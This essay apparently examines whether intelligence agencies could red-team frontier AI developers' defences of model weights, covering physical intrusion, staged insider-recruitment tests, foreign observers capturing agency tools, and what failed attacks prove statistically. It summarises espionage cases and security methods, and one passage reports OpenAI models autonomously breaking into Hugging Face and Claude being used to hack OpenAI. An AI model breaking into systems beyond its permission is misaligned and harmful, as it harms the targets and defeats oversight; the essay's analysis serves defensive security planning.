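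A developer could close much of the gap in time and equipment by hiring a commercial team for a year and paying engineers to build the equipment the team needs. It could also rent the testers an office next door, where they could try to join the developer's Wi-Fi without first breaking into a neighbour's network. This would skip the first half of the attack in Washington, but the developer would lose little because it has no control over its neighbours' security.

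Couriers and employees' homes are harder to test. A courier company could agree to let a tester pose as one of its drivers, and an employee could agree to a test of her home network. But her flatmates would also have to agree, and anyone who has agreed will be more careful than usual. A developer that asks for volunteers will probably hear from the employees who are most careful about security, whereas a foreign intelligence service might choose an employee because her home is badly protected.

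### What a government team would risk

Government officers could bring better equipment and more convincing cover than a commercial team. But they would still need the neighbours' consent or some other legal basis to break into the neighbours' networks, and they would be unlikely to get either for a friendly exercise. They would also put their future work at risk.

The Dutch published the names and passports of all four men. After the American indictment, TechTarget quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, as saying that officers whose work requires travel "won't be able to do that anymore". Phone records showed that some of the men's phones had first connected to a mast near a GRU barracks in Moscow, and one man had kept the receipt for a taxi from a street behind the barracks. Data on the equipment they abandoned confirmed that they had used it at the hotel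 in Lausanne and at another in Kuala Lumpur.

The developer's cameras would record the officers' faces and show how they got through a door, though a friendly developer wouldn't publish any of this on purpose. Its visitor system may keep their photographs, and the landlord may have cameras too. In Iowa, the sheriff told a reporter that surveillance video showed the testers crouching down. If the police arrest one of the officers, they may also take fingerprints and a photograph, and the case could end up in court. The agency could avoid an arrest by warning the police in advance, as Iowa's officials should have done, but then more people would know about the test.

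The agency could reduce these risks by sending officers who no longer work abroad, with equipment it bought for the test. It could also ask the developer to hand over the recordings, but the developer needs some of them to judge whether its guards should have spotted the intruders. The agency can replace an exploit, but an officer whose face is known may never be able to work abroad again, so it would probably lend retired or openly employed specialists long before it lent anyone who works under cover.

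### Gladstone AI's data centre visit

In November 2024, Harris and Harris toured a data centre with intelligence professionals and former members of elite special forces units. The site held AI hardware for one of the large cloud companies. The group had permission to look around and didn't stage an attack.

One of the former operators thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of the facility, which was worth about $2 billion. The facility's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months, perhaps a year. According to Harris and Harris, every widely used assessment they knew of had overlooked this weakness, and simple add-ons would block the cheapest versions of the attack.

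Outsiders can't check these claims because Harris and Harris redacted the method and the component, and don't name the facility or the operators. They also randomised the length of the redactions, so readers can't tell how much is missing. The attack they describe in most detail would destroy equipment, whereas a thief would want to leave the data centre running. The report is therefore weak evidence about how easily someone could steal weights from such a building.

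The visit that Harris and Harris describe is evidence that former operators can walk through a building and notice weaknesses its owners have missed. Such a visit doesn't risk an active officer's cover or use a secret tool. Its findings may still need to be kept secret, since Harris and Harris say their sources asked them not to describe the weaknesses in detail.

### Offices and the draft SL5 standard

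Developers' offices may be easier to spy on than their data centres. Harris and Harris warn that laser microphones and similar devices can pick up conversations, and that a dense city gives their operators plenty of cover. These devices threaten research ideas more than model weights. Harris and Harris recommend new buildings far from cities, even though some researchers may refuse to move there.

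The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would allow an office in San Francisco to connect to the isolated network if it meets the same physical requirements as the other sites. These follow the American government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that muffles sound, and shielding must block radio signals. The standard forbids windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and nobody may be inside alone. The standard also bans wireless devices, so neither of the GRU's Wi-Fi attacks would work directly on this network. They could still work on the company's ordinary office network, or on an employee's laptop in a hotel.

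Commercial testers can check much of this. They can try to follow someone through the double doors, or set off an alarm and time the response, as DeMercurio and Wynn did. The draft allows five minutes for a response if protected material is lying open and 15 if it is locked away. The Iowa deputies arrived "within minutes" according to Ars Technica, but after about 40 minutes according to DCOD, so it isn't clear whether they would have met either limit.

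TEMPEST defences are harder for a commercial team to judge. An engineer can measure how much signal gets through a wall, but can't say whether the wall is good enough without knowing how sensitive a foreign service's receiver is. The draft does not settle how strong the equipment racks' shielding must be. It also lets the company's own security chief certify the building, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Government specialists could inspect the walls and measure the leaks without sending anyone in under cover. They would also know more about foreign receivers, though they might not be free to tell the company why a wall had failed.

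## Can a test include the recruitment of employees?

An employee with a badge can get past the interlocking doors and shielded walls that the draft SL5 standard uses to keep strangers out. She can also get a tool onto an isolated network, as somebody apparently did for Stuxnet at Natanz. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

RAND lists pressure on the organisation itself as well as bribery, extortion and the placing of candidates. Bribery can be subtle. The officer needn't reveal whom he works for and can choose a story that fits the employee's views. If she thinks AI is advancing too fast, he can propose a scheme that supposedly slows it down. Cuba recruited Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst, through her opposition to US policy in Central America. Some people take a bribe without realising it, because they think somebody is paying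 them to try out a new product.

An officer can begin extortion by persuading an employee to copy one harmless-looking file, then threatening to report her unless she copies more. Placing a candidate takes longer, but technology companies look for similar qualifications, so a state can use people it trained years before it chose the target. An investor might also pressure the company by insisting that it use a partner's software. That attack goes through the company's owners and directors, and RAND's main remedy is to vet investors.

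### Three court cases

The case closest to a theft from an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. The files described the chips and software of the supercomputers on which Google trains AI models. There were more than 500 of them, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting his own company, an intern used his badge to make it seem he was in the office.

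A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. But in August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of espionage. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports the judge's finding that nothing at the trial linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government, and that the evidence merely suggested he later developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The theft convictions stood, and Ding was sentenced to a year in prison less one day, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing and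 that the State Department has since put sanctions on his business network.

The case is therefore good evidence of insider theft but doesn't prove that a state recruited anyone. According to prosecutors, Ding began copying files before a Chinese company offered him a job.

Saudi Arabia recruited two Twitter employees: Ahmad Abouammo, who managed the company's media partnerships in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah, an engineer. In 2014 and 2015 they looked up private information about users, including critics of the Saudi government. Twitter's internal tools already let them see this data, so they didn't have to break into anything. Abouammo received a luxury watch and large payments, and in 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia before the FBI could arrest him.

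Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, used a false name and invited aviation engineers to China to give talks. An engineer from GE Aviation accepted in 2017 and later cooperated with the FBI. Xu asked him for increasingly specific technical information and arranged to meet him in Belgium, where police arrested Xu in 2018. An American jury convicted him of espionage in 2021. The trial made public his alias, his cover organisation and his messages to the engineer, so no Chinese officer could safely use them again.

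### What a company can't agree to

A developer can let the NSA attack its computers, with the owner's agreement if they are rented, but it has no right to let the agency exploit an employee's marriage, debts or parents. Blackmail is a crime against the person threatened, even if her employer permits it. If she agrees to it herself, she knows the threat is empty, so her reaction shows very little about how she would respond to a real one.

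An employment contract could include consent to unannounced tests. That consent might reasonably cover a fake job offer, but it could hardly cover a threat to expose an employee's affair or to arrest a brother abroad who has not consented himself.

A realistic test could also reveal the agency's secret methods to the company. Before a real approach, officers find people with access, learn what each wants or fears, and decide how to win one over. An employee who reported a realistic approach would tell the company's security staff who contacted her, what he already knew about her and what he offered. After several such reports, the staff might work out where the agency gets its information about people and what kinds of cover it prefers.

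The basic methods of persuasion are old, however, and RAND cites an American government booklet that describes common ones. A test would instead risk exposing a particular officer, cover company or source of personal data. As in a physical test, the agency could send a retired officer with a new cover story, so secrecy is probably a smaller obstacle here than consent.

### From phishing to a staged bribe

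Phishing tests are the least intrusive, and many companies already run them. The testers send staff a deceptive email and count how many people click on the link and how many report it. This measures carelessness, which is a poor guide to loyalty. RAND suggests a slightly bolder test that is closer to recruitment, in which the security team approaches employees to see whether they report the contact. A message like Xu's invitation to give a talk would be enough. This wouldn't show how an employee would respond to a recruiter who had befriended them over six dinners.

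Giving the testers an employee's login goes further without deceiving anyone in person. RAND includes this at SL3, and it shows what someone could reach with a stolen or borrowed account. The company should try several kinds of account, since researchers and system administrators have very different access. But this doesn't test what an employee could do in person, such as carrying a disk out of the building or asking a colleague for a favour.

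A test can use an employee who agrees to play the thief. A few executives know, and she tries to remove a large dummy file that the company protects exactly as it protects the weights. The test shows whether alarms go off, whether guards search bags and whether anyone asks questions. RAND's SL4 benchmark has a similar exercise, in which a team starts at the server that holds the weights and looks for ways to get information out. Ding's case suggests useful variations, such as having the employee copy the file a little at a time for months or lend her badge to someone else.

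This test may make the defences look worse than they are. RAND cites a Pentagon study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. An employee who is only acting has no secret debts and no grudge against her manager, so her colleagues have less to notice. She also knows she won't go to prison, which should make her bolder than a real thief.

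The company can also test its recruitment process with a planted hire. The agency supplies a qualified engineer who applies for a job in the normal way, and only a few executives know. Telling these executives also helps to make the test lawful, because Executive Order 12333, which sets the basic rules for American intelligence agencies, generally requires people who join a domestic organisation on an agency's behalf to disclose that affiliation to appropriate officials there.

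The agency then has to decide how much of the engineer's past to invent. If she applies with her real name and record, the background check has nothing to find, and the company learns only how quickly a newcomer can get near the weights. A false record would test the check but might reveal how the agency makes false records. Better vetting increases that risk. Thiergart and colleagues would sort staff into five levels by their access, and at the top two, investigators would interview both the employee and her references, so the agency would have to supply references who could lie convincingly. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearance, but leave open whether it is enough. A planted hire could provide some evidence, though one person's success or failure wouldn't settle the question. Her colleagues would also spend months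 working with someone who was deceiving them.

A staged offer is the most intrusive of these tests. Police forces run integrity tests in which, for example, an undercover officer hands in a wallet full of cash and investigators check whether all the cash is recorded. At an AI developer, a tester might pose as a consultant and offer an engineer money for a document that looks secret but is harmless. The most useful result is whether the engineer reports the offer, because an employee who quietly refuses protects the document but leaves the consultant free to try a colleague.

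RAND's SL4 benchmark includes "occasional employee integrity testing", though the entry doesn't specify whether this means staged temptations or questionnaires. RAND says it is unclear how well such tests predict behaviour, but that at least some have deterred misconduct. Before staging a recruitment offer, the company also has to decide what to do if an employee accepts. It could dismiss her or move her to other work. If government officers made the offer and prosecutors charged her, her lawyers would probably argue that the government had induced her to commit the crime (entrapment).

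### Trust and foreign-born staff

Staff who learn about staged offers may stop trusting recruiters, people they meet at conferences and perhaps each other. Some may leave for a competitor that doesn't do this. These effects would seriously harm a company whose researchers need to talk freely.

The tests could also single out employees born abroad. Xu's target at GE Aviation was born in China, and a realistic tester might look for similar people. These employees have good reason to worry about how the results would be used. The Wire China describes a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin under the Justice Department's China Initiative, which the Biden administration ended in 2022. A court acquitted one defendant, Professor Anming Hu, on all charges, as LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021) reports. Even in Ding's case, the judge said in 2025 that he "can't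 shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought it if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The same judge later called Ding's theft systematic and brazen, so bias can be a concern even when the defendant is guilty.

One reply is that the company can choose whom to test by their access and ignore where they were born. At SL3, RAND would let no more than 20 people make copies of the weights, and the company could test all of them, including executives. The FBI's most damaging spy, Robert Hanssen, was born in Chicago and said he spied for money. Choosing by access makes the test less realistic, since a foreign service may well look for employees with relatives it can threaten. But those employees need protection more than testing. If they think the company already suspects them, they are less likely to report a real threat, which would help the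 foreign service.

The damage to trust is easier to limit. The company can announce that it runs such tests, ask for consent when it hires people, and promise not to punish anyone for a first mistake. Announcing the tests also gives employees a good reason to report an odd offer, if they think it may be a test. These measures are a fairly convincing answer for fake invitations and small staged offers, but a much weaker one when a tester befriends someone for a year, because the employee may care more about the lost friendship than about the company's policy.

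### How hard would recruitment be?

In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo argues that no head of a frontier developer has 50 employees whom they can be 98% sure wouldn't steal the weights. Even with 50 such employees, giving them all full access would leave only about a 36% chance that nobody leaked the weights (0.98^50). Nevo's example assumes that each person decides independently.

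Staged offers can't show whether employees are even that trustworthy. To be 95% confident that at least 98 out of every 100 such offers would fail, the company would need 149 refusals in a row, about three times the number of people in Nevo's example. Even then, it would know only how its staff respond to a stranger with a modest bribe. A foreign service can spend a year learning what one person wants, threaten her family if that doesn't work, and try someone else if she refuses, and it needs to succeed only once. Some insiders act without being approached, as prosecutors say Ding did.

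Testers therefore can't learn much about how hard recruitment would be, but they can assume that a foreign service has already recruited an employee and measure the damage she could do. The company can also do more to limit that damage than to prevent recruitment. Thiergart and colleagues want two people to authorise any critical operation on the most sensitive models. With Nevo's figures, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of the 50 would steal the weights, but only about a 26% chance that at least two would, and those two would still have to find each other. One cooperating employee can check whether the rule works by trying to copy the dummy file alone.

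## What if a foreign service is already inside the company?

A foreign service that has recruited an employee or broken into a developer's network can watch the test as well as try to steal the weights. If it controls a machine that the agency attacks, it can record the exploit and the implant. If it can see the company's monitoring, it learns which attacks set off an alarm. The final report may be the most useful thing it can steal, because the report describes a working route to the weights that the company hasn't yet closed. Closing it may take a while, as it did with one of the Pentagon's weapon systems.

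A foreign service that can hide inside a frontier developer is probably one that the agency spies on, so the agency should above all keep its tools hidden from that service. If the service saw them, it could start searching its own networks for them the same day.

The test could also help the intruder stay hidden. The few employees who know about the test may assume a strange login belongs to the agency and tell the defenders to ignore it. To avoid this mistake, they would have to check every alert against an up-to-date list of the agency's actions. The worry is realistic, since the NSA's red team came across foreign spies on Pentagon networks in 1997.

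### Buckeye's copy of an NSA implant

Two Chinese hacking groups are known to have used the Equation Group's tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec's *Buckeye*, published in 2019, describes a group that had been spying since at least 2009, mainly on organisations in the United States. On 31 March 2016 Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong with a variant of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group implant, and an hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. The Shadow Brokers didn't release DoublePulsar until April 2017.

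Buckeye delivered the implant with its own exploit tool, which used two Windows flaws that Microsoft didn't yet know about. The Equation Group had also exploited the first, but Buckeye seems to have found the second itself. Buckeye apparently stopped work in mid-2017, yet somebody was still using the tools in September 2018. Somebody also built a new version of the exploit tool in March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft patched the second flaw.

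Symantec didn't know how Buckeye had got the implant. It favoured the explanation that Buckeye had rebuilt the tools from captured network traffic, perhaps after watching an Equation Group attack. It found less support for two other explanations, that Buckeye had got into a badly secured Equation Group server or that an insider had leaked the tools. Buckeye never used the Equation Group's software for managing its tools, so Buckeye had probably obtained only a few of them.

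*UPSynergy* (Lechtik and Grossman, 2019), a study for the security firm Check Point, gives further evidence that Buckeye had worked from a recording. Buckeye's programmers had built the exploit's network messages by hand, using fixed numbers where the values normally change with each connection. They had also left in fragments of messages that the tool never used, along with what looks like the name of a computer. They needed the second zero-day to make the exploit work on newer versions of Windows. The Equation Group already had an exploit that worked on those versions, so Buckeye probably didn't have the NSA's own files.

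If this is right, Buckeye made the recording on a machine it could monitor. Lechtik and Grossman thought this was probably a Chinese machine that the NSA had attacked. It could also have been a machine elsewhere that Buckeye had broken into before the NSA arrived. An agency testing an AI developer would have to fear that a foreign service had done the same there.

Symantec said in a press statement (Scoop, *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*) that this was the first case it had seen of a group recovering unknown tools used against it and attacking others with them. The practice may be more common, because security firms can count only the cases they detect.

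### APT31's clone

In the other case, APT31, also a Chinese group, seems to have had the original tool to copy from. Its exploit gave it full control of a Windows computer it had already entered. The American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin caught the exploit and reported it to Microsoft, which patched the flaw in March 2017 and attributed the exploit to APT31. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), also for Check Point, showed that the exploit was a copy of EpMe, an Equation Group exploit that had existed since at least 2013.

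The two exploits laid out their data in memory in the same way and shared arbitrary details unrelated to the flaw, including a pair of characters that makes no sense in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. These similarities suggest copying, but they don't show who copied whom. Better evidence that APT31 did the copying comes from its version, Jian, which contained code for Windows 2000 even though that system never had the flaw. The Equation Group had a good reason to write that code, because its version, EpMe, shared a module with another exploit that did work on Windows 2000, while APT31 had no known reason to write it. A debugging message in Jian also referred to the wrong kind of flaw, so its programmers may not have fully understood what they were copying.

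The earliest timestamp inside Jian is from October 2014, and the finished tool dates from May 2015. A programmer can fake a timestamp, but the May 2015 date fits a folder name that the programmers left in the file.

Itkin and Cohen concluded that APT31 had the actual files for both the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of EpMe. APT31 could have captured them when the Equation Group attacked a Chinese target, or another network that APT31 was also monitoring. It could also have stolen them from the Equation Group's own servers. Itkin and Cohen don't choose between these explanations.

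Both cases suggest that a service can rebuild a rival's tool after seeing it in use, and that the public may not find out for years. Neither proves that a service captured a rival's tools on a third party's network. More than six years passed between Jian's earliest timestamp and the article that identified it as a copy. The NSA may have known sooner. If it didn't, it could have gone on using EpMe against a service that already knew how to recognise it. The copy was probably also used against Americans, since Lockheed Martin found it.

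### Known break-ins at AI companies

The public record gives only a rough idea of how likely it is that a developer already has an intruder. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and the one breach they name is an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. RAND had earlier mentioned the leak of a leading model, but a leak need not involve an intruder. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, reports that somebody got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and exposed details of how its AI systems were designed. An intruder would also be likely to learn about a test from email and internal messages.

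Several more break-ins became public in 2026. *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Later that month independent researchers needed only about two days to get into OpenAI. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* describes how they used Claude to exploit a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's discussion forum. Login tokens from the forum also worked on employees' ChatGPT accounts, and through one of those accounts the researchers could read OpenAI's private code. People familiar with the company's systems said that this code includes its algorithmic secrets but probably not its weights. The researchers stopped there and told OpenAI, which a foreign service would not have done.

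The closest thing to a theft of weights happened in October, when criminals twice got into Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for other businesses. In the second attack, they came in through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) lists unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers among the data the attackers reached. Fireworks isn't a frontier developer, and it noticed the second intrusion the same day. But these criminals wanted to resell access to AI models, and heavy use by strangers shows up on somebody's bill, which makes them easier to notice than spies who only watch and copy.

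Some rivals copy models without breaking in. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude to operators it links to the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using Claude's answers to improve its own models. This is evidence of strong interest in American models, but not of an intruder on Anthropic's network.

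The Cipher Brief says that Chinese operations have breached systems at Microsoft. None of these accounts identifies a foreign service inside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but that is weak evidence that none is there. The Washington Times (2024) reported a story from Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI about a developer's security official who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the company's had appeared in China. The story is third-hand, but it illustrates an easy mistake, since a service that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it secret. Harris also said that American work was being stolen "on a routine basis", though the article gives no evidence that readers could check.

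A year in which a developer finds no observer on its network is weak evidence that none is there. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an observer is present, and the developer's own monitoring would find one within a year 30% of the time. If a year passes and it finds nobody, the chance that an observer is there falls only to about 15%.

### The chance of losing a tool

Now suppose the agency runs four tests in a year. There is a 20% chance that an observer is present all year, and an observer who is present has a 50% chance of capturing the tool in any one test. The chance of losing the tool in a single test is then 10%. The chance of losing it at least once in four tests is

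0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁴) ≈ 0.19, or about 19%.

Both inputs are guesses, but the result shows that more than half of the year's risk comes from the first test. The total is 10% after one test, 15% after two and 17.5% after three. It can never exceed 20%, because in the other 80% of cases nobody is watching. (If there were instead a fresh, independent 20% chance of an observer each quarter, the total would be about 34%.)

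An agency should therefore reuse a tool it has already risked at the company, if the tool still works there. If the agency brings a different tool to each test, the chance of losing at least one is still 19%, but the average number it loses rises from 0.19 to 0.4 a year.

Even a 10% chance that a foreign service is watching the test can change the agency's decision. In the worked example based on Axelrod and Iliev's model, an agency with a long-lived tool could accept a test worth 0.2 if the tool had at least a 78% chance of surviving. Suppose the company's other precautions give the tool an 85% chance. If the agency counts a captured tool as lost, the 10% risk of being watched lowers that to about 77%, so the agency should refuse.

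### Precautions during the test

The agency could limit its attack to a part of the network that the company has isolated from the rest. An observer elsewhere in the company would then see nothing, but the test would also miss most of the routes an attacker might take to the weights. The company might also be wrong that this part is isolated. The Washington organisation that Russian hackers broke into made that mistake about its guest Wi-Fi.

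Separate logging keeps the test more realistic. The company sends the test records to machines that only a few people can reach, so an observer on the main network can't read them afterwards. The observer can still record the attack while it happens, as Buckeye apparently did, or copy files from a machine the agency has entered.

Telling few people about the test protects the plan and the final report, if those people also keep both off the company's email and messaging systems. It doesn't stop an observer who is already on a machine where the test can be seen. Secrecy also gets harder after the test, because an observer can learn a lot from the engineers' list of repairs.

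Starting with less valuable tools is the easiest precaution to recommend, since they may well be enough. But the early attacks may alert the foreign service, which could then prepare to record the better tools. The agency could plant a harmless, distinctive piece of code in the first test and watch for copies elsewhere, but given the Jian case, it shouldn't assume it is safe just because none turns up within a year.

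### Hunting for the intruder first

None of these measures removes a foreign service that is already inside the company, so the agency should look for one before it tests anything. Its specialists would search the company's logs and machines for traces of foreign tools and for unexplained behaviour. They should be better at this than the company because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, AI developers lack the government's access to classified intelligence about threats.

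Suppose the hunt has a 70% chance of finding an observer if one is present. If it finds nobody, the chance that one is present falls from 20% to about 7%, and the risk of losing the tool in one test falls from 10% to 3.5%. In the example above, the tool's chance of survival goes back up to 82%, so the agency can agree to the test.

The hunt may well be more useful to the company than the test, because it may catch somebody who is trying to steal the weights rather than just show how somebody could.

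But a hunt puts different secrets at risk. The agency may recognise a foreign implant only because it has broken into the foreign service's servers or has a source there. If the observer sees the agency's specialists search for a particular file, he learns that they know about it, and his service may work out how they found out. The service can also design its next tools to avoid that kind of search, as Soviet engineers did with the typewriter bugs in Moscow.

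The agency can hide what it is looking for by copying the company's logs and disks and searching them on its own premises. It would miss anything that exists only in a running computer's memory, such as one of Buckeye's programs. The company would also have to hand over a lot of data about its staff and research.

The two sides should agree beforehand on what to do if they find an intruder. The company will want to remove the intruder immediately, but the agency may prefer to watch for a while, to learn how a rival service works and to avoid revealing that the intrusion has been noticed. If the intruder could reach the weights, the company should insist on removal. It should then keep looking for signs of intrusion before it lets the test begin, because the hackers in Washington came back after a quiet month.

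## What does a failed attack show if the strongest methods were excluded?

An agency that holds back its best tools can still attack the developer with the rest. If it reaches the weights, the developer is also vulnerable to anyone who has those tools and better ones, as the Pentagon's networks were in 1997. This holds unless the company helped the testers. If they started with an employee's login, their success proves weakness only against attackers who can get a login themselves.

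A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. The defences may be good, or the testers may have lacked a tool that would have worked, and the company can't easily tell which. The failure is evidence only about the methods the testers tried. Three calculations illustrate how little a failed attack can show. Their inputs are invented, but the conclusions don't depend much on the exact figures.

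### Closing one route out of four

Suppose a foreign service has four routes to the weights. An attack over the network succeeds with a chance of 0.3, a hardware implant with 0.4, close access with 0.3 and a recruited employee with 0.4. Each route leads all the way to the weights, and success or failure on one doesn't affect the others. The service fails only if all four routes fail, so its chance of getting the weights is

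1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.82, or 82%.

The agency tests only the network route. The company fixes what the testers find, which cuts the chance on that route to 0.05, and the next test will almost certainly fail. But the foreign service's overall chance is still

1 − (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.76, or 76%.

Even if the company closed the network route completely, the service would have a 75% chance.

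The assumption that each route is complete is often realistic. RAND notes that different kinds of attack can often act as independent paths to the weights, and that extra spending against one kind doesn't make up for gaps in the defence against another. A forgotten copy of the weights is enough to undo otherwise excellent security. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that attackers look for the weakest link, so a red team that tests only some of an AI system's components isn't imitating them properly.

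Some attacks, however, need several steps. If the service had to succeed at all four in turn, its chance would be only 1.4%, and cutting its chance at the first step to 5% would reduce that to 0.24%, so the company would get the full benefit of its repair. SL5's independent layers are meant to make an attacker succeed at several steps in turn, but a team that can try only one step can't show whether they do.

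The other assumption, that the routes don't affect each other, is weaker. A company that is careless about passwords may also be careless about visitors. If success on the four routes overlapped as much as possible, the service's overall chance would be 40%, the same as for its best single route, and repairing the network wouldn't lower it.

A test that excludes some methods is like a survey with missing answers. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey in which nobody reports a burglary, which is better evidence that burglary is rare if 99% of the population answered than if 10% did. The restricted test is in a worse position than the survey with few answers. People who ignore a survey may be much like those who reply, but the agency left out certain methods because they work so well.

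### How much should a failed attack raise confidence?

Now suppose that well-informed people give a developer a 20% chance of being secure, meaning that a top state operation would fail against it. A full team with every secret tool gets into 80% of insecure firms. A restricted team gets into 20% of them. Neither team ever gets into a secure one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the developer is secure after a failed attack is

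0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × *m*),

where *m* is the chance that the team fails against an insecure firm. For the full team *m* is 0.2, and confidence rises from 20% to 56%. For the restricted team *m* is 0.8, and confidence rises only to 24%. The two teams may have written the same sentence in their reports, that they didn't reach the weights.

A breach by either team would show that the developer's defenses can be beaten, but the full team has a 64% chance of succeeding and the restricted team only 16%.

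Repeating the restricted test with the same tools adds limited evidence, because a firm that kept these testers out in spring will probably keep them out again in summer. If the results were independent, eight failures in a row would raise confidence slightly more than one failure by the full team. But if the testers can beat only firms with one particular kind of flaw, a second failure adds no evidence.

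The restricted team's low success rate assumes that the developer has already fixed its easy flaws, which today's developers probably haven't done. If the team could get into 60% of insecure firms, its failure would raise confidence that a firm is secure to 38%, a useful increase. As developers improve, a failed attack with ordinary tools will be weaker evidence of security, because those tools will fail against nearly all of them.

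A 20% starting point is also generous, because RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. If we start from 5% instead, a failed attack by the full team raises confidence to 21%, and a failed attack by the restricted team raises it to 6%.

### Four repelled tests in a row

A company that repels all four of Nevo's quarterly exercises in a year will want to cite its record. Medical researchers have the same problem when they give a new treatment to a few patients and none of them suffers the side effect they were worried about. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive a limit for such cases. If an event has chance *p* each time, the chance of seeing none in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this 5%:

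*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With four tests, *p* is 53%. A team with that success rate would still fail all four about once in 20 years of testing.

This is an upper limit, and the best guess is lower. If every success rate had seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected success rate after four failures would be 17%. The company would need to repel 29 tests, or more than seven years of quarterly exercises, to bring the upper limit below 10%, and 59 tests to bring it below 5%.

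The formula assumes that the chance of success stays the same and that the results are independent. A company that makes repairs after every test should do better over time, though new software and staff can undo some of the improvement. More importantly, the limit applies only to the testing team's success rate, not to that of a foreign service with better tools.

A foreign service may also make more than four attempts. A team that succeeds one time in ten has a 66% chance of failing all four tests. A service with the same success rate that tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting in at least once.

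Testers could learn more by measuring effort as well as success or failure. In 1996, *Conference Report* described an experiment at Chalmers University in Sweden in which students tried to break into a system. Breach times seemed to follow an exponential distribution with an average of four hours, which means that the chance of success in the next hour didn't depend on how long the students had been trying. If that were true of a professional team, a failed 90-day attack would rule out, at 95% confidence, only average break-in times below about 30 days. An average of 60 days would remain plausible, and a foreign service with three years would then almost certainly succeed. Students attacking one system are a poor guide to a state operation, but the calculation shows why the length of a failed test matters.

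### Herley's one-way argument

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that no test can show that a system is secure. Calling a system secure means predicting, with no end date, that nothing bad will happen to it. A breach refutes that prediction, but a long period without one doesn't confirm it, because a breach could still happen later. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident. That doesn't prove the password is secure, and no one can disprove the claim that it will eventually be guessed.

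The same asymmetry affects claims about defensive measures. A successful attack on a company that uses a measure refutes the claim that the measure is sufficient. To refute the claim that it is necessary, somebody would have to observe that a company is secure without it, and nobody can observe that a company is secure. New attacks can therefore add measures to the list of requirements, but no observation can remove one, an effect Herley calls a ratchet.

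He finds the same difficulty with the weaker claim that a measure improves security. If companies with and without it fare equally well, its supporters can say that it is a second line of defence, like lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks.

A red team could in principle refute the claim that SL5's measures are sufficient to stop most OC5 operations, though one theft wouldn't be enough, because the claim covers only "most" of them. No red team can show that seven independent layers would be enough, so it can't refute the claim that a company needs eight.

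Herley's argument is also a problem for people who want harder tests. After every failed attack, they can say that a better-equipped attacker would have succeeded and ask the agency to bring more of its secret tools next time. Herley gives "a sufficiently motivated attacker" as an example of a condition too elastic for anyone to show that it has been met. An agency that accepted the argument for harder tests would risk a more valuable tool after each failure and never have a reason to stop.

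His remedy is to state the conditions in advance. A failed attack would refute the claim that "this team, with these methods, will reach the weights within six months." Anyone who thinks a developer is weak should have to name the team and the deadline before the test starts. The agency can then decide whether settling that claim is worth risking the tools required.

Under this argument, a failed attack can't prove that a system is secure, but it can still be evidence. In the second calculation, the full team's failure raised confidence from 20% to 56%. Herley accepts this kind of reasoning, and thinks probability estimates are very useful once one assumes realistic limits on what attackers know and can afford. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) takes a more hopeful view of the asymmetry. It proposes that security claims should develop as scientific theories do in Karl Popper's philosophy, with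 each counterexample leading to a better claim. A failed attack then counts in the developer's favour to the extent that the testers seriously tried to find a counterexample, and a team without its best tools has made only a partial attempt.

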